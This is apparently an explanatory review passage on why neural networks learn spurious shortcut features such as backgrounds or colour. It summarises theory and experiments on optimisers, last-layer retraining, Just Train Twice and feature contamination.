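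If fitted examples contribute little to further training because their margins are large, keeping the margins small should help. The paper tests this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In one test, on Colored MNIST, the network must tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and the output penalty raised this to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned colour, and on blank coloured images its predictions followed colour as consistently as the ordinary network's did. But it made those predictions with less confidence, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

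The same paper also trained networks to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The gains on both tasks probably overstate what the penalty would achieve in practice, because the Colored MNIST settings were chosen with access to the test distribution and the hair task needed separate settings for each class. Colour also predicted the Colored MNIST training labels better than shape did, since a quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited shape to 75% accuracy. Starvation is therefore not the only reason the ordinary network relied on colour.

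### The first moments of training

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) work out the conditions under which a network learns a shortcut faster than the true feature at the start of training. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. This kernel stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinite width.

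Suppose each bird image has a label y and a background a, both +1 or −1, which agree in a fraction α of the images. The network adds the outputs of two parts, one that receives only the bird and one that receives only the background. A training step on image i changes the bird part's output on image j in proportion to βᶜyᵢyⱼ and the background part's output in proportion to βˢaᵢaⱼ, where βᶜ and βˢ are the strengths of the bird and background features.

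At the start, each example pushes towards its own label with an average strength of ½. All these pushes agree in the bird part, so its contribution to the margin grows at a rate of βᶜ/2. In the background part, the examples whose background disagrees with their label cancel some of the others, which leaves a rate of βˢ(2α − 1)/2. The network therefore learns the background faster when

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ.

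If the background is strong enough relative to the bird, the expected loss on birds with the wrong background initially rises above the loss from pure guessing. The background has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird when 95% of the backgrounds agree with the label, and at least twice as strong when 75% agree.

The fixed kernel leaves out much of what happens in real networks, whose features change during training. It also removes the accelerating growth that gives a leading feature a large advantage in the patch model. Fazla and Hashemi also assume that no weight is used for both the bird and the background, and that all birds of one class are equally similar to each other. In a second version, they let the strengths vary from image to image, and predictions then improve from the start for some birds with misleading backgrounds but get worse for others. Both versions cover only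 an initial period of unspecified length.

Because 2α − 1 is never more than 1, the shortcut can be learned faster only if it is also stronger, and the theorem does not explain why backgrounds should be stronger than birds. Fazla and Hashemi do report that a real network learned the shortcut faster. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, and regularly tested it on the birds and the backgrounds separately. For land birds on land, its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

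### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, proposed a different explanation in March 2026, based on how briefly one can describe the training labels. To send someone the labels of N images they already have, you can send a model that predicts the labels, followed by corrections. The total cost in bits, apart from a part that is the same for every model, is

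L + N × D,

where L is the length of the model's description and D is the average number of extra bits per label due to its imperfect predictions. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network ends up using whichever features make this total smallest.

When N is small, the model with the shortest description is preferred even if it predicts poorly. As N grows, accuracy matters more, and a model with a longer description but better predictions becomes preferred when N reaches the difference in L between the two models divided by their difference in D.

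Suppose that a model based on background colour takes 500 bits to describe and uses 0.3 bits more than necessary to encode each label, while a model based on the bird takes 3,500 bits and uses 0.1 extra bits per label. The bird model gives the shorter total description, counting both model and labels, beyond 3,000/0.2 = 15,000 images. A third model also recognises where the photographs were taken and uses which birds are common in each place. It takes 23,500 bits and uses no extra bits per label, so it gives a shorter total than the bird model beyond 20,000/0.1 = 200,000 images, but it fails on photographs from new places. As the dataset grows, the network therefore stops relying on background colour at 15,000 images and starts relying on location at 200,000, so it relies mainly on the bird only between those sizes.

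Marty and colleagues tested this with another version of Colored MNIST. Each image had a digit, a colour and a watermark in the last column of pixels. The watermarks came from a bank of random patterns, which the network had to memorise in order to use them. To estimate L for a feature, they trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative, and added up how much worse each network's predictions were than the final network's. A feature is simple by this measure if a network needs few examples to learn it.

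As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using digits in one experiment, and from digits to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations, and a larger bank of watermarks delayed the switch, as predicted. This is good evidence that the difficulty of learning each feature separately can predict which one a network will use when both are present. The real switches were more gradual than predicted because the theory compares only models that use entirely separate features. Switching points would be much harder to estimate in natural photographs, where many partly informative features overlap.

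### How the optimiser changes the order

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step and moves furthest along directions with large gradients. Adam, for many years the default optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as the rest. Muon, which has recently become popular for training language models, splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions and makes them all the same size.

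Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD and Adam on data with one cluster of negative examples and two clusters of positive ones. The best boundary is bent, but a straight one does fairly well. They prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses a single coordinate, while a simplified Adam without momentum learns a bent one that uses both. The loss in these proofs has a constant slope, so examples contribute just as much to the gradient after they are fitted. Simplicity bias can therefore arise without gradient starvation. In experiments on six benchmarks with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, Adam did better than SGD. However, Adam does not reliably prevent simplicity bias. It did not help in the two-dimensional experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, and Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity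 bias with several optimisers.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2025) similarly analyses a simplified version of the Muon optimiser. In a linear model with classes of unequal size, gradient descent learns the direction for each class at a rate of μ²p + σₓ², where p is the class's share of the data, μ is the length of its average input and σₓ² is the noise variance. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, μ = 1 and σₓ² = 0.125, the rates are 0.625, 0.425 and 0.325. The simplified Muon learns all three directions at the same rate until each is complete. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so the advantage for rare classes exists only if training stops early. On a Colored MNIST task where colour matched the digit 99% of the time, Muon improved sooner than two other optimisers on digits with the wrong colour.

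Learning features at equal speeds helps when a network would otherwise learn the shortcut first, but hurts when it would otherwise learn the true feature first. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, showed both cases in one experiment. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the label, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was relatively faint, networks trained with SGD learned mostly the digit at first and reached higher peak accuracy than those trained with Muon, which learned the digit and the pixel at the same time. When the pixel was brighter, networks trained with SGD learned it first, and those trained with Muon did better.

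*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon handle noise, blur and other image corruptions better than those trained with Adam. This does not conflict with the result of Dragutinović and colleagues, because such corruptions damage an image without reversing the link between a shortcut and the label.

### Low-frequency shortcuts in textures

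Some shortcuts are patterns in the image rather than visible objects. An image can be broken down into patterns of different spatial frequency, from slow changes in brightness across the picture (low) to fine detail (high). In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the class depends largely on fine texture, such as recognising tissue types under a microscope, fabrics and kinds of ground. Networks trained on these images based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, which mainly carry shading and camera effects.

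When Şirin and colleagues removed these low-frequency components from both the training and test images, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. The finer detail had been the better predictor, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the imperfect linear coordinate, but here in real photographs. On images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, the gain was up to 40%. On blurred images accuracy could rise or fall, because blur damages the fine detail that the network had now learned to use. Removing low frequencies added only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, but 4% and 8% in two tests on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. Large pretrained models sometimes relied on low frequencies too.

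The grass in Shen and colleagues' example is the opposite kind of shortcut because it is mostly fine texture. Whether the shortcut lies in coarse or fine detail depends on the task, and blurring the images would suppress a fine-detail shortcut but leave a coarse one in place.

### Where the accounts disagree

Simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, does not depend on a feature's strength. A faint pixel needs the same boundary as a bright one, so by this measure the network should learn both equally readily. But Dragutinović and colleagues found that brightness decided which feature SGD learned first, as the speed calculations predict. Those calculations have a limit, because in Shah and colleagues' theorem the network relies on the simple feature even if it is much weaker. The two results are compatible if strength multiplies the initial push towards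 a feature, since the push towards the theorem's complex feature starts near zero and multiplying it has little effect.

The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict when more data is added in the same proportions. Neither Fazla and Hashemi's condition nor the corrected speed of a recurring shortcut depends on the number of examples, so the network should still learn the same feature first. The compression account predicts that, with enough data, the network will rely on a different feature. Marty and colleagues observed such switches, but they compared networks at the end of training, so the order of learning could have stayed the same.

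Memorisation could reconcile the two. In the patch model, more data slows the memorisation of each example but not the learning of features. With few examples, the network can fit the exceptions to a colour shortcut by memorising their noise, but with many it learns the digit first. The same reasoning applies to the watermarks, since each pattern becomes worth learning only once it appears in enough images. Measuring the network's reliance on each feature throughout training, at several dataset sizes, would show whether more data changes the order in which it learns the features or only how much it relies on them at the end.

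The compression account also leaves out training time. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks to find which bits of a string determine its label, a task that becomes harder as the string gets longer. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers sometimes did worse with more distinct examples. Their training accuracy was also low, so they had not finished learning. The effect weakened but did not disappear when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. Simpler fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but were worse at learning from noisy features.

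Marty and colleagues allow a model's description length to depend on the learning algorithm, so their theory could accommodate differences between architectures and optimisers, but it would need separate measurements for each. The speed calculations predict an optimiser's effect directly from how it scales the gradient, but so far only for simple models and early training.

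## Does a network still learn the true feature once it has a shortcut?

One view is that a network that learns a shortcut first does not go on to learn the true feature, because gradient starvation leaves too little gradient to learn it. Another is that the network learns both features and makes mistakes only because its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. If the true feature is present, retraining the last layer is enough, but if it is missing, the whole network needs retraining.

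### A proof that the shortcut can win

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that suppression can happen in a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number, the shortcut, equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The other numbers are random. The shortcut depends on only one number, whereas no straight boundary captures the true rule.

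SGD trains both layers together and draws fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise. Glasgow (2024) showed that a network trained this way learns XOR from roughly d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut.

Each neuron has input weights w and an output weight a, and contributes a × max(0, w·x) to the output. At the start of training, the average push on its shortcut weight is a(½ − λ), regardless of that weight's size. The push towards XOR is weaker by a factor of about √d. Inputs that begin (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) have the same label but push the neuron's first two weights in opposite directions, and these pushes cancel unless the neuron is active for only one of the two inputs. This is rare with small random weights in a high-dimensional space, because whether the neuron is active nearly always depends on the other coordinates.

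Training then goes through three phases, where η is the step size:

- In the first, which lasts about √(log d / d)/η steps, each neuron's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight.
- In the second, about (log log d)/η steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially until they dominate all the others. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but from a much smaller initial push. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on almost every input is simply the third number.
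- The third phase takes up most of the training. The shortcut's growth slows, and the true feature is now actively held back.

In this last phase, each step changes a shortcut weight s by about

η s (1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) and γ is the average margin on the examples where the shortcut is right. The large margin on these examples causes gradient starvation. The shortcut weight has also become so large that it alone decides whether a neuron is active, and the opposing pushes on the XOR weights cancel almost completely.

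The theorem requires λ to be far below 1/log d, so the fraction of examples that are exceptions to the shortcut approaches zero as d grows. After as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR alone, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. The XOR weights grow from their tiny starting values by no more than a power of log d. The failure is therefore in the hidden layer, which contains little of the XOR feature for a new last layer to use.

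### What a fixed share of exceptions changes

If the share λ of examples that are exceptions to the shortcut stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 for 10% exceptions. At that margin, the loss slope is 0.1 for the 90% of examples that fit the shortcut and 0.9 for the other 10%, so the two groups' gradients for the shortcut cancel. Both groups still strengthen the true feature.

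LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case for a single idealised neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the true feature grows exponentially at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

If the true feature's weight starts at 0.01 and the learning rate η is 0.05, the true feature overtakes the shortcut after about 250 steps with 10% exceptions, 1,200 with 1% and 8,100 with 0.1%. Rare exceptions delay the true feature roughly in proportion to their rarity, but the network still learns it.

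No one has yet proved this result for a whole network with a fixed share of exceptions, but simulations with 100-dimensional inputs agree with this calculation. When exceptions were common enough, some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It also kept the shortcut, with some neurons responding to the shortcut and others to XOR, as in the second view of shortcuts.

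### Replacing the last layer

The best-known evidence that networks learn both the true feature and the shortcut comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains a network in the standard way. It then discards the last layer, freezes the rest of the network and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.

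In the Waterbirds dataset, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land. A network trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the test images showed the same birds on plain grey. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94% with the same change. On the standard benchmark, fitting a new last layer to about 500 images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background does help on most images.

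However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs that includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted a last layer to a network whose earlier layers had trained only on ImageNet, not Waterbirds, and it reached 88.7%. When the network started from random weights, a new last layer reached only 53.9%, but the 4,795 images in Waterbirds may be too few to learn about birds from. The Waterbirds results therefore show that a network can keep a feature it already has despite a shortcut, but they hardly test whether it can learn the feature when the shortcut is present.

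The celebrity photographs are a better test because there are far more of them. A network trained from random weights to classify hair colour had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and training a new last layer raised it to 85.0%. The original network must therefore have learned a good deal about hair colour, even though gender was available as a shortcut.

### Can a new last layer find features the network never learned?

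Kirichenko and colleagues also used Shah and colleagues' paired images, which place a simple handwritten digit above a more complex picture. They trained networks from random weights and made the digit agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of examples. At 95% and 99%, a new last layer could identify the lower picture almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut. At 100%, the new layer still did well when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when the lower picture was a car or truck.

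A new last layer can reach high accuracy even if the network never saw the feature during its original training, so high accuracy does not prove that the network learned the feature then. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone and then fitted a last layer to the full images. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy when the lower picture was a digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. With a perfect shortcut, networks trained on whole images clearly beat this control only for digits, at 99%, so there is little sign that they learned anything specific to clothing, cars or trucks. When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions to the shortcut, they beat the control on all three tasks.

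An experiment on coloured digits shows a more gradual loss. The network was trained to sort digits into five classes, each usually shown in its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which was 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated.

| Colour matches the class | Standard training | With a new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
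| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Replacing the last layer raises accuracy from zero to about 80% even with a nearly perfect shortcut, so most of the failure is in that layer. But the new layer also does worse as the shortcut gets stronger, so the earlier layers have learned the digits less well.

In large image networks, too, the last layer accounts for only part of the reliance on shortcuts. Standard ImageNet networks tend to rely on texture more than shape. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the standard network classified it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer to images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

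### Later tests of last-layer retraining

Retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the new data are unbalanced, so some researchers suspected that the retraining itself corrects a fault. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested one such explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. It relies on neural collapse, a state in which a network produces nearly the same features for all training examples of a class. The features of new examples would not be collapsed, so a last layer fitted to them might find a better boundary. But neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on four benchmarks.

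The gain from retraining the last layer came mainly from using better-balanced data. Retraining on new data with the same imbalance as the training set did not improve on standard training, while retraining on better-balanced data greatly improved worst-group accuracy. This fits the view that the last layer weights each feature by how well it predicts the labels in the data used to fit that layer. This comparison does not measure how well the earlier layers learned the true feature.

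A true feature might also survive in the early layers but disappear before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends the method by training the new classifier on features selected from all layers. Most of the selected features came from the deeper layers, which suggests that true features don't usually disappear this way.

### Just Train Twice

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should be on examples where the shortcut fails. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use this to correct for the shortcut without knowing which training examples are exceptions. They train one network for a limited time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second network from scratch with those examples repeated many times.

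On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the water birds pictured on land. These images made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the network's mistakes. The second network reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for standard training. When Liu and colleagues replaced each selected image with another from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The improvement therefore came from raising the share of exceptions, and the particular images hardly mattered.

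The timing also supports the premise. The method worked best when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data. A network that stops too early has not yet settled on the shortcut, and one that trains too long also learns the exceptions, so it no longer gets them wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the early phases in their proof set a minimum for this training time.

The premise holds less well for text. On a task where negation words are a shortcut for detecting contradictions between two sentences, the worst group made up 2.2% of the mistakes, only about twice its share of the data. The method also depends on choosing the right settings, even for images. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Someone therefore still has to identify the shortcut in a small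 validation set.

Just Train Twice trains its second network from scratch, so it works whether or not the first network would eventually learn the true feature. Its success is evidence about the order in which networks learn features, but it does not show whether the shortcut suppresses the true feature or the network eventually learns both.

### When a stronger shortcut helps

In the XOR model, a more reliable shortcut makes the true feature harder to learn. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) found the opposite in small transformers. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

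They trained each network for 15,000 passes through 16,384 examples and tested it on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 right at any check during training. The networks had different numbers of layers and attention heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which numbers in the sequence to use. The table shows the share of the 30 runs at each setting that succeeded.

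| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of examples | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At 90%, both kinds of network learned the shortcut almost at once. The one-layer networks almost always kept using it until the end of training and got nearly every test sequence wrong. Many two-layer networks did the same at first but later reached 100% test accuracy, after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 training passes.

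Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once the network fits the examples that agree with the shortcut, only the exceptions still produce large gradients. A two-layer network can use these gradients to learn a second solution, but a one-layer network has no room for one. In the successful networks, the attention heads shifted away from the largest number and came to represent whether each number was odd or even.

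Large gradients from the exceptions cannot be the whole explanation, because the trapped networks had them too. In one-layer, one-head networks, the exceptions' gradient was 2.4 times as large as the other group's when the shortcut was right in 70% of examples, and 8.8 times as large at 90%. These figures don't account for group size. At 90%, the other group has nine times as many examples, so the two groups' total gradients are almost equal in size, and they point in nearly opposite directions. The same balance stops the shortcut's growth in the XOR model. To escape it, a network needs a change that helps with the exceptions without harming the rest, and a second layer may make such a change possible.

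In two-layer, two-head networks at 90%, the ratio averaged 16.8, well above nine. But the ratio varied widely between runs and was measured at the end of training, so learning the true rule could have caused the larger ratio rather than resulted from it. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

The shortcut may also have helped by teaching part of the true rule. To check whether the largest number is odd, a network has to distinguish odd numbers from even ones, which it also needs to do for the sum. In two-layer, two-head networks at 90%, the heads represented this distinction well when the shortcut was at its strongest, with a rank correlation of 0.80 out of a possible 0.87. At 50%, where the shortcut is useless and the network never learned it, the correlation at the comparable point was 0.29. A shortcut like using grass to recognise cows doesn't help in this way, because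 detecting grass isn't part of recognising a cow.

Other variants also fit this explanation. In one, the label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3 and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number, so the two would agree by chance in a third of examples. Two-layer, two-head networks never succeeded at that level of agreement, but they succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right in 15% of examples and in 90% when it was right in half. Both imbalances make the first number's remainder informative about the label. On an easier task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the same network succeeded in all ten runs at every level, including 50%. Imbalance seems to help when the network struggles to learn the true rule without it.

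The benefit of depth is less consistent. When the label was again the remainder after division by 3 but the shortcut came from the largest number, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs at its best setting, and no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%. Success also did not always last. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% when the shortcut was right in 90% of examples, but 15 of those 21 later fell back towards the shortcut.

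### Which differences could reconcile the results?

Differences in the share of exceptions and the length of training explain much of the disagreement. The XOR theorem covers a shortcut that is almost never wrong, and only follows training for about as long as a network would need to learn XOR alone. Kirichenko and colleagues found strong evidence of both features in networks trained from random weights when at least 1% of examples were exceptions. The transformers that escaped the shortcut were trained on data with at least 10% exceptions, for up to 60,000 steps. A shortcut can therefore appear to have suppressed the true feature when the network has had too few exceptions or too little training.

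The studies also differ in whether they measure the network's own accuracy or the accuracy of a new last layer fitted to its features. The network's own accuracy can suggest that the shortcut suppressed the true feature when the network has learned both. With the coloured digits, the network got every exception to the shortcut wrong, but a new last layer got most of them right. Fitting a new last layer can instead overstate how much of the true feature the network learned alongside the shortcut, because the new layer can use features learned for something else. Waterbirds is the clearest case, because pretraining on ImageNet had already taught the network most of the bird features it needed.

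Depth probably matters less than the contrast between the transformers suggests. The XOR network has only two layers and no attention, yet it learned both features in simulations with enough exceptions to the shortcut. A network needs spare capacity that the shortcut does not control, and how many layers this takes depends on the task.

In the XOR model, exceptions to the shortcut keep pushing the network towards the true feature because no exception appears twice. A large network that trains repeatedly on the same photographs can memorise the exceptions instead, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did. Training such a network for longer on the same data would do little to help it learn the true feature.

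## Do networks learn background features that do not predict the label?

The speed formula for shortcuts gives a growth rate of zero for background features, such as fences that appear equally often with and without cows, because the updates from the two classes cancel. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Contamination* that this cancellation can fail. In their model, a ReLU network learns background features along with the true ones, which they call feature contamination, and its loss rises when the background changes.

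The cancellation works in the patch model because a filter is applied to one patch at a time, so its response to a patch of fence is the same whether or not there is a cow elsewhere in the picture. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each input is a single vector, the sum of all its features. A neuron responds to the whole sum, so when the fence is present, the cow also affects whether the neuron is active.

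### The data model

Each input has the form

x = y × Σ zⱼmⱼ (true features) + Σ zⱼmⱼ,

where the vectors mⱼ are orthonormal, as in the patch model, and zⱼ is the strength of feature j. In training, every strength is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The label y sets the sign of the true features and has no effect on the background. In the shifted test data the true features behave as before, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0.

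This setup rules out several other reasons for failure. The background does not predict the label, so it is not a shortcut. The true features are enough to classify every example, and a simple projection would separate them from the background. Each training step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise them.

The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, with output weights fixed at +1/m or −1/m. Training uses weight decay and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yF(x)), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

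### How the background gets into a neuron

A ReLU neuron learns only from examples that activate it. If its output weight is positive, each of these examples pushes the neuron's weights towards the input if it is from class +1 and away from it if it is from class −1.

Because the starting weights are random, some of these neurons respond slightly more to class +1 than to class −1. The true features change sign with the label, so examples from both classes push a neuron's weights in the same direction along those features, and the difference in its response grows. Soon the neuron is active on nearly all examples of class +1 and almost none of class −1. The examples that activate it push its weights towards everything they contain, including the background. The examples that would have cancelled the background part no longer activate the neuron, so they don't change its weights.

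While the examples are still unfitted, the push towards a background feature of average strength μ is roughly

(μ/2m)(P₊ − P₋),

where P₊ and P₋ are the shares of each class that activate the neuron. This has the same form as the speed of a shortcut, with activation rates in place of the feature's frequencies. In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the shortcut came to control which neurons were active. Here the true features control it, and the background grows as a side effect.

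### An example with one neuron

Suppose the true feature is +1 in photographs with a cow and −1 in photographs without one. The background feature, brightness, is +1 in every training photograph because the photographer worked only in daylight. A neuron with an output weight of +1 starts with a weight of 0.1 on the true feature and 0 on brightness. Its weighted sum is 0.1 for photographs with a cow and −0.1 for the others, so only photographs with a cow activate it.

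Each cow photograph raises both weights by the same amount. Training stops when the response to a cow reaches 1, with the weights at 0.55 and 0.45. The response to photographs without cows stays at −0.1, so those photographs never change the weights.

If the ReLU is removed, photographs without a cow do affect the weights. Each is (−1, 1), so training moves the weights away from it, in the direction (1, −1). The two classes' effects on the brightness weight cancel, and training ends with a weight of 1 for the cow and 0 for brightness. The table compares the two neurons on photographs taken in daylight and at dusk, when brightness is −1.

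| Photograph | True feature | Brightness | ReLU neuron | Linear neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear cow, daylight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faint cow, daylight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Clear cow, dusk | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Faint cow, dusk | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ReLU neuron outputs zero for a faint cow at dusk, even though it has learned the true feature. A mirror-image neuron for the other class, with weights of −0.55 and 0.45, would also output zero for this photograph. The pair's combined output would then be zero, so the shift leaves this small network with no prediction rather than a wrong one.

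The example also depends on brightness having a positive average. If half of the training photographs in each class had been taken at dusk, the cow photographs' updates to the neuron's brightness weight would have cancelled each other, and the neuron would have learned only the true feature.

### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues prove four results for a large number of features d₀ in a space of d dimensions, where d is above d₀². With step size η and high probability over the starting weights:

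- After about m/(η√d) steps, a constant fraction of the neurons are active on almost every example of one class and almost none of the other.
- After about m/(ηd₀) steps, these neurons respond substantially to the background features as well as to the true ones.
- Slightly later, the expected loss is close to zero on the training distribution but of constant order on the shifted one, up to logarithmic factors.
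- In a linear network, each neuron's response to each background feature stays no larger than about 1/√d, roughly its random starting size.

The third result concerns the loss rather than the error rate. The theorem assumes fewer background features than true ones, by a factor of about log d₀, so the shift may remove only a small part of the margin. If the margin falls from 1 to 0.8, the hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.2, but the network still classifies the example correctly. The theorem therefore proves that the neurons learn background features and that this raises the loss after a shift, but it does not prove that accuracy falls sharply.

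In simulations with 32 features of each kind and 256 neurons, the loss on shifted data stayed high while the training loss approached zero. The same happened with three other activation functions, with both layers trained by an Adam-type optimiser, and with a non-linear true rule. It even happened when Zhang and colleagues trained the network to output the strengths of the true features directly, although a linear network trained on that task did not learn the background features.

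### Copying a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on real images that resembles the last simulation. If networks fail on new kinds of data because their training objective does not lead them to good features, then giving them good features to copy should help. These features came from six pretrained teacher networks, most of them versions of CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned web images and works unusually well on unfamiliar images.

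Each student had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights. It trained on ordinary training images to reproduce the teacher's representation, the list of numbers the network computes for an image before classifying it. Zhang and colleagues then froze both networks, fitted a linear classifier to each on the ordinary training set, and tested both networks on eight datasets with a shift.

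Five of these were variants of ImageNet, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that are hard for standard networks to classify. The others were wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and sketches for a classifier trained on other kinds of picture (DomainNet). The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for iWildCam and accuracy in per cent for the rest. The ImageNet rows average the five variants.

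| Dataset and architecture | Teacher, ordinary data | Student, ordinary data | Teacher, shifted data | Student, shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
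| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| DomainNet, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

Zhang and colleagues measured how much more accurate each network was on shifted data than standard networks with the same accuracy on ordinary data. On the ImageNet variants, the students' average advantage was only about half the teachers'.

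In Zhang and colleagues' detailed results, the students for the ImageNet vision transformer, iWildCam and DomainNet did not match their teachers on ordinary data, although Zhang and colleagues state that the students did. Those students' poor results on shifted data are therefore weaker evidence of feature contamination. The clearest evidence comes from the four ImageNet ResNets, which scored within a point of their teachers on ordinary images but 8 to 12 points below them on shifted ones.

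### Could shortcuts or training data explain the gap?

Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain this gap, because any shortcuts in the teacher's representation should hurt a student that copies it about as much as they hurt the teacher.

This argument assumes that the student computes the representation in the same way as the teacher, but the student could have found new shortcuts to it. Suppose one of the teacher's numbers measures how cow-like a shape is. The student can predict that number fairly well from grass. Relying on grass would produce an error on a photograph of a cow in a desert, where the teacher's number stays high. But training on plain labels would penalize that reliance too, and such photographs are no more common when the student trains on the teacher's numbers. The experiment therefore does not rule out shortcuts as a cause of the gap.

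Another possibility is that CLIP had already seen images like those in the tests. Zhang and colleagues answer by citing an experiment in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed near-duplicates of the test images from its training data. Several of those researchers later weakened this answer in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that renditions such as drawings and paintings still made up at least 6.4% of the reduced training set, or around 11 million images.

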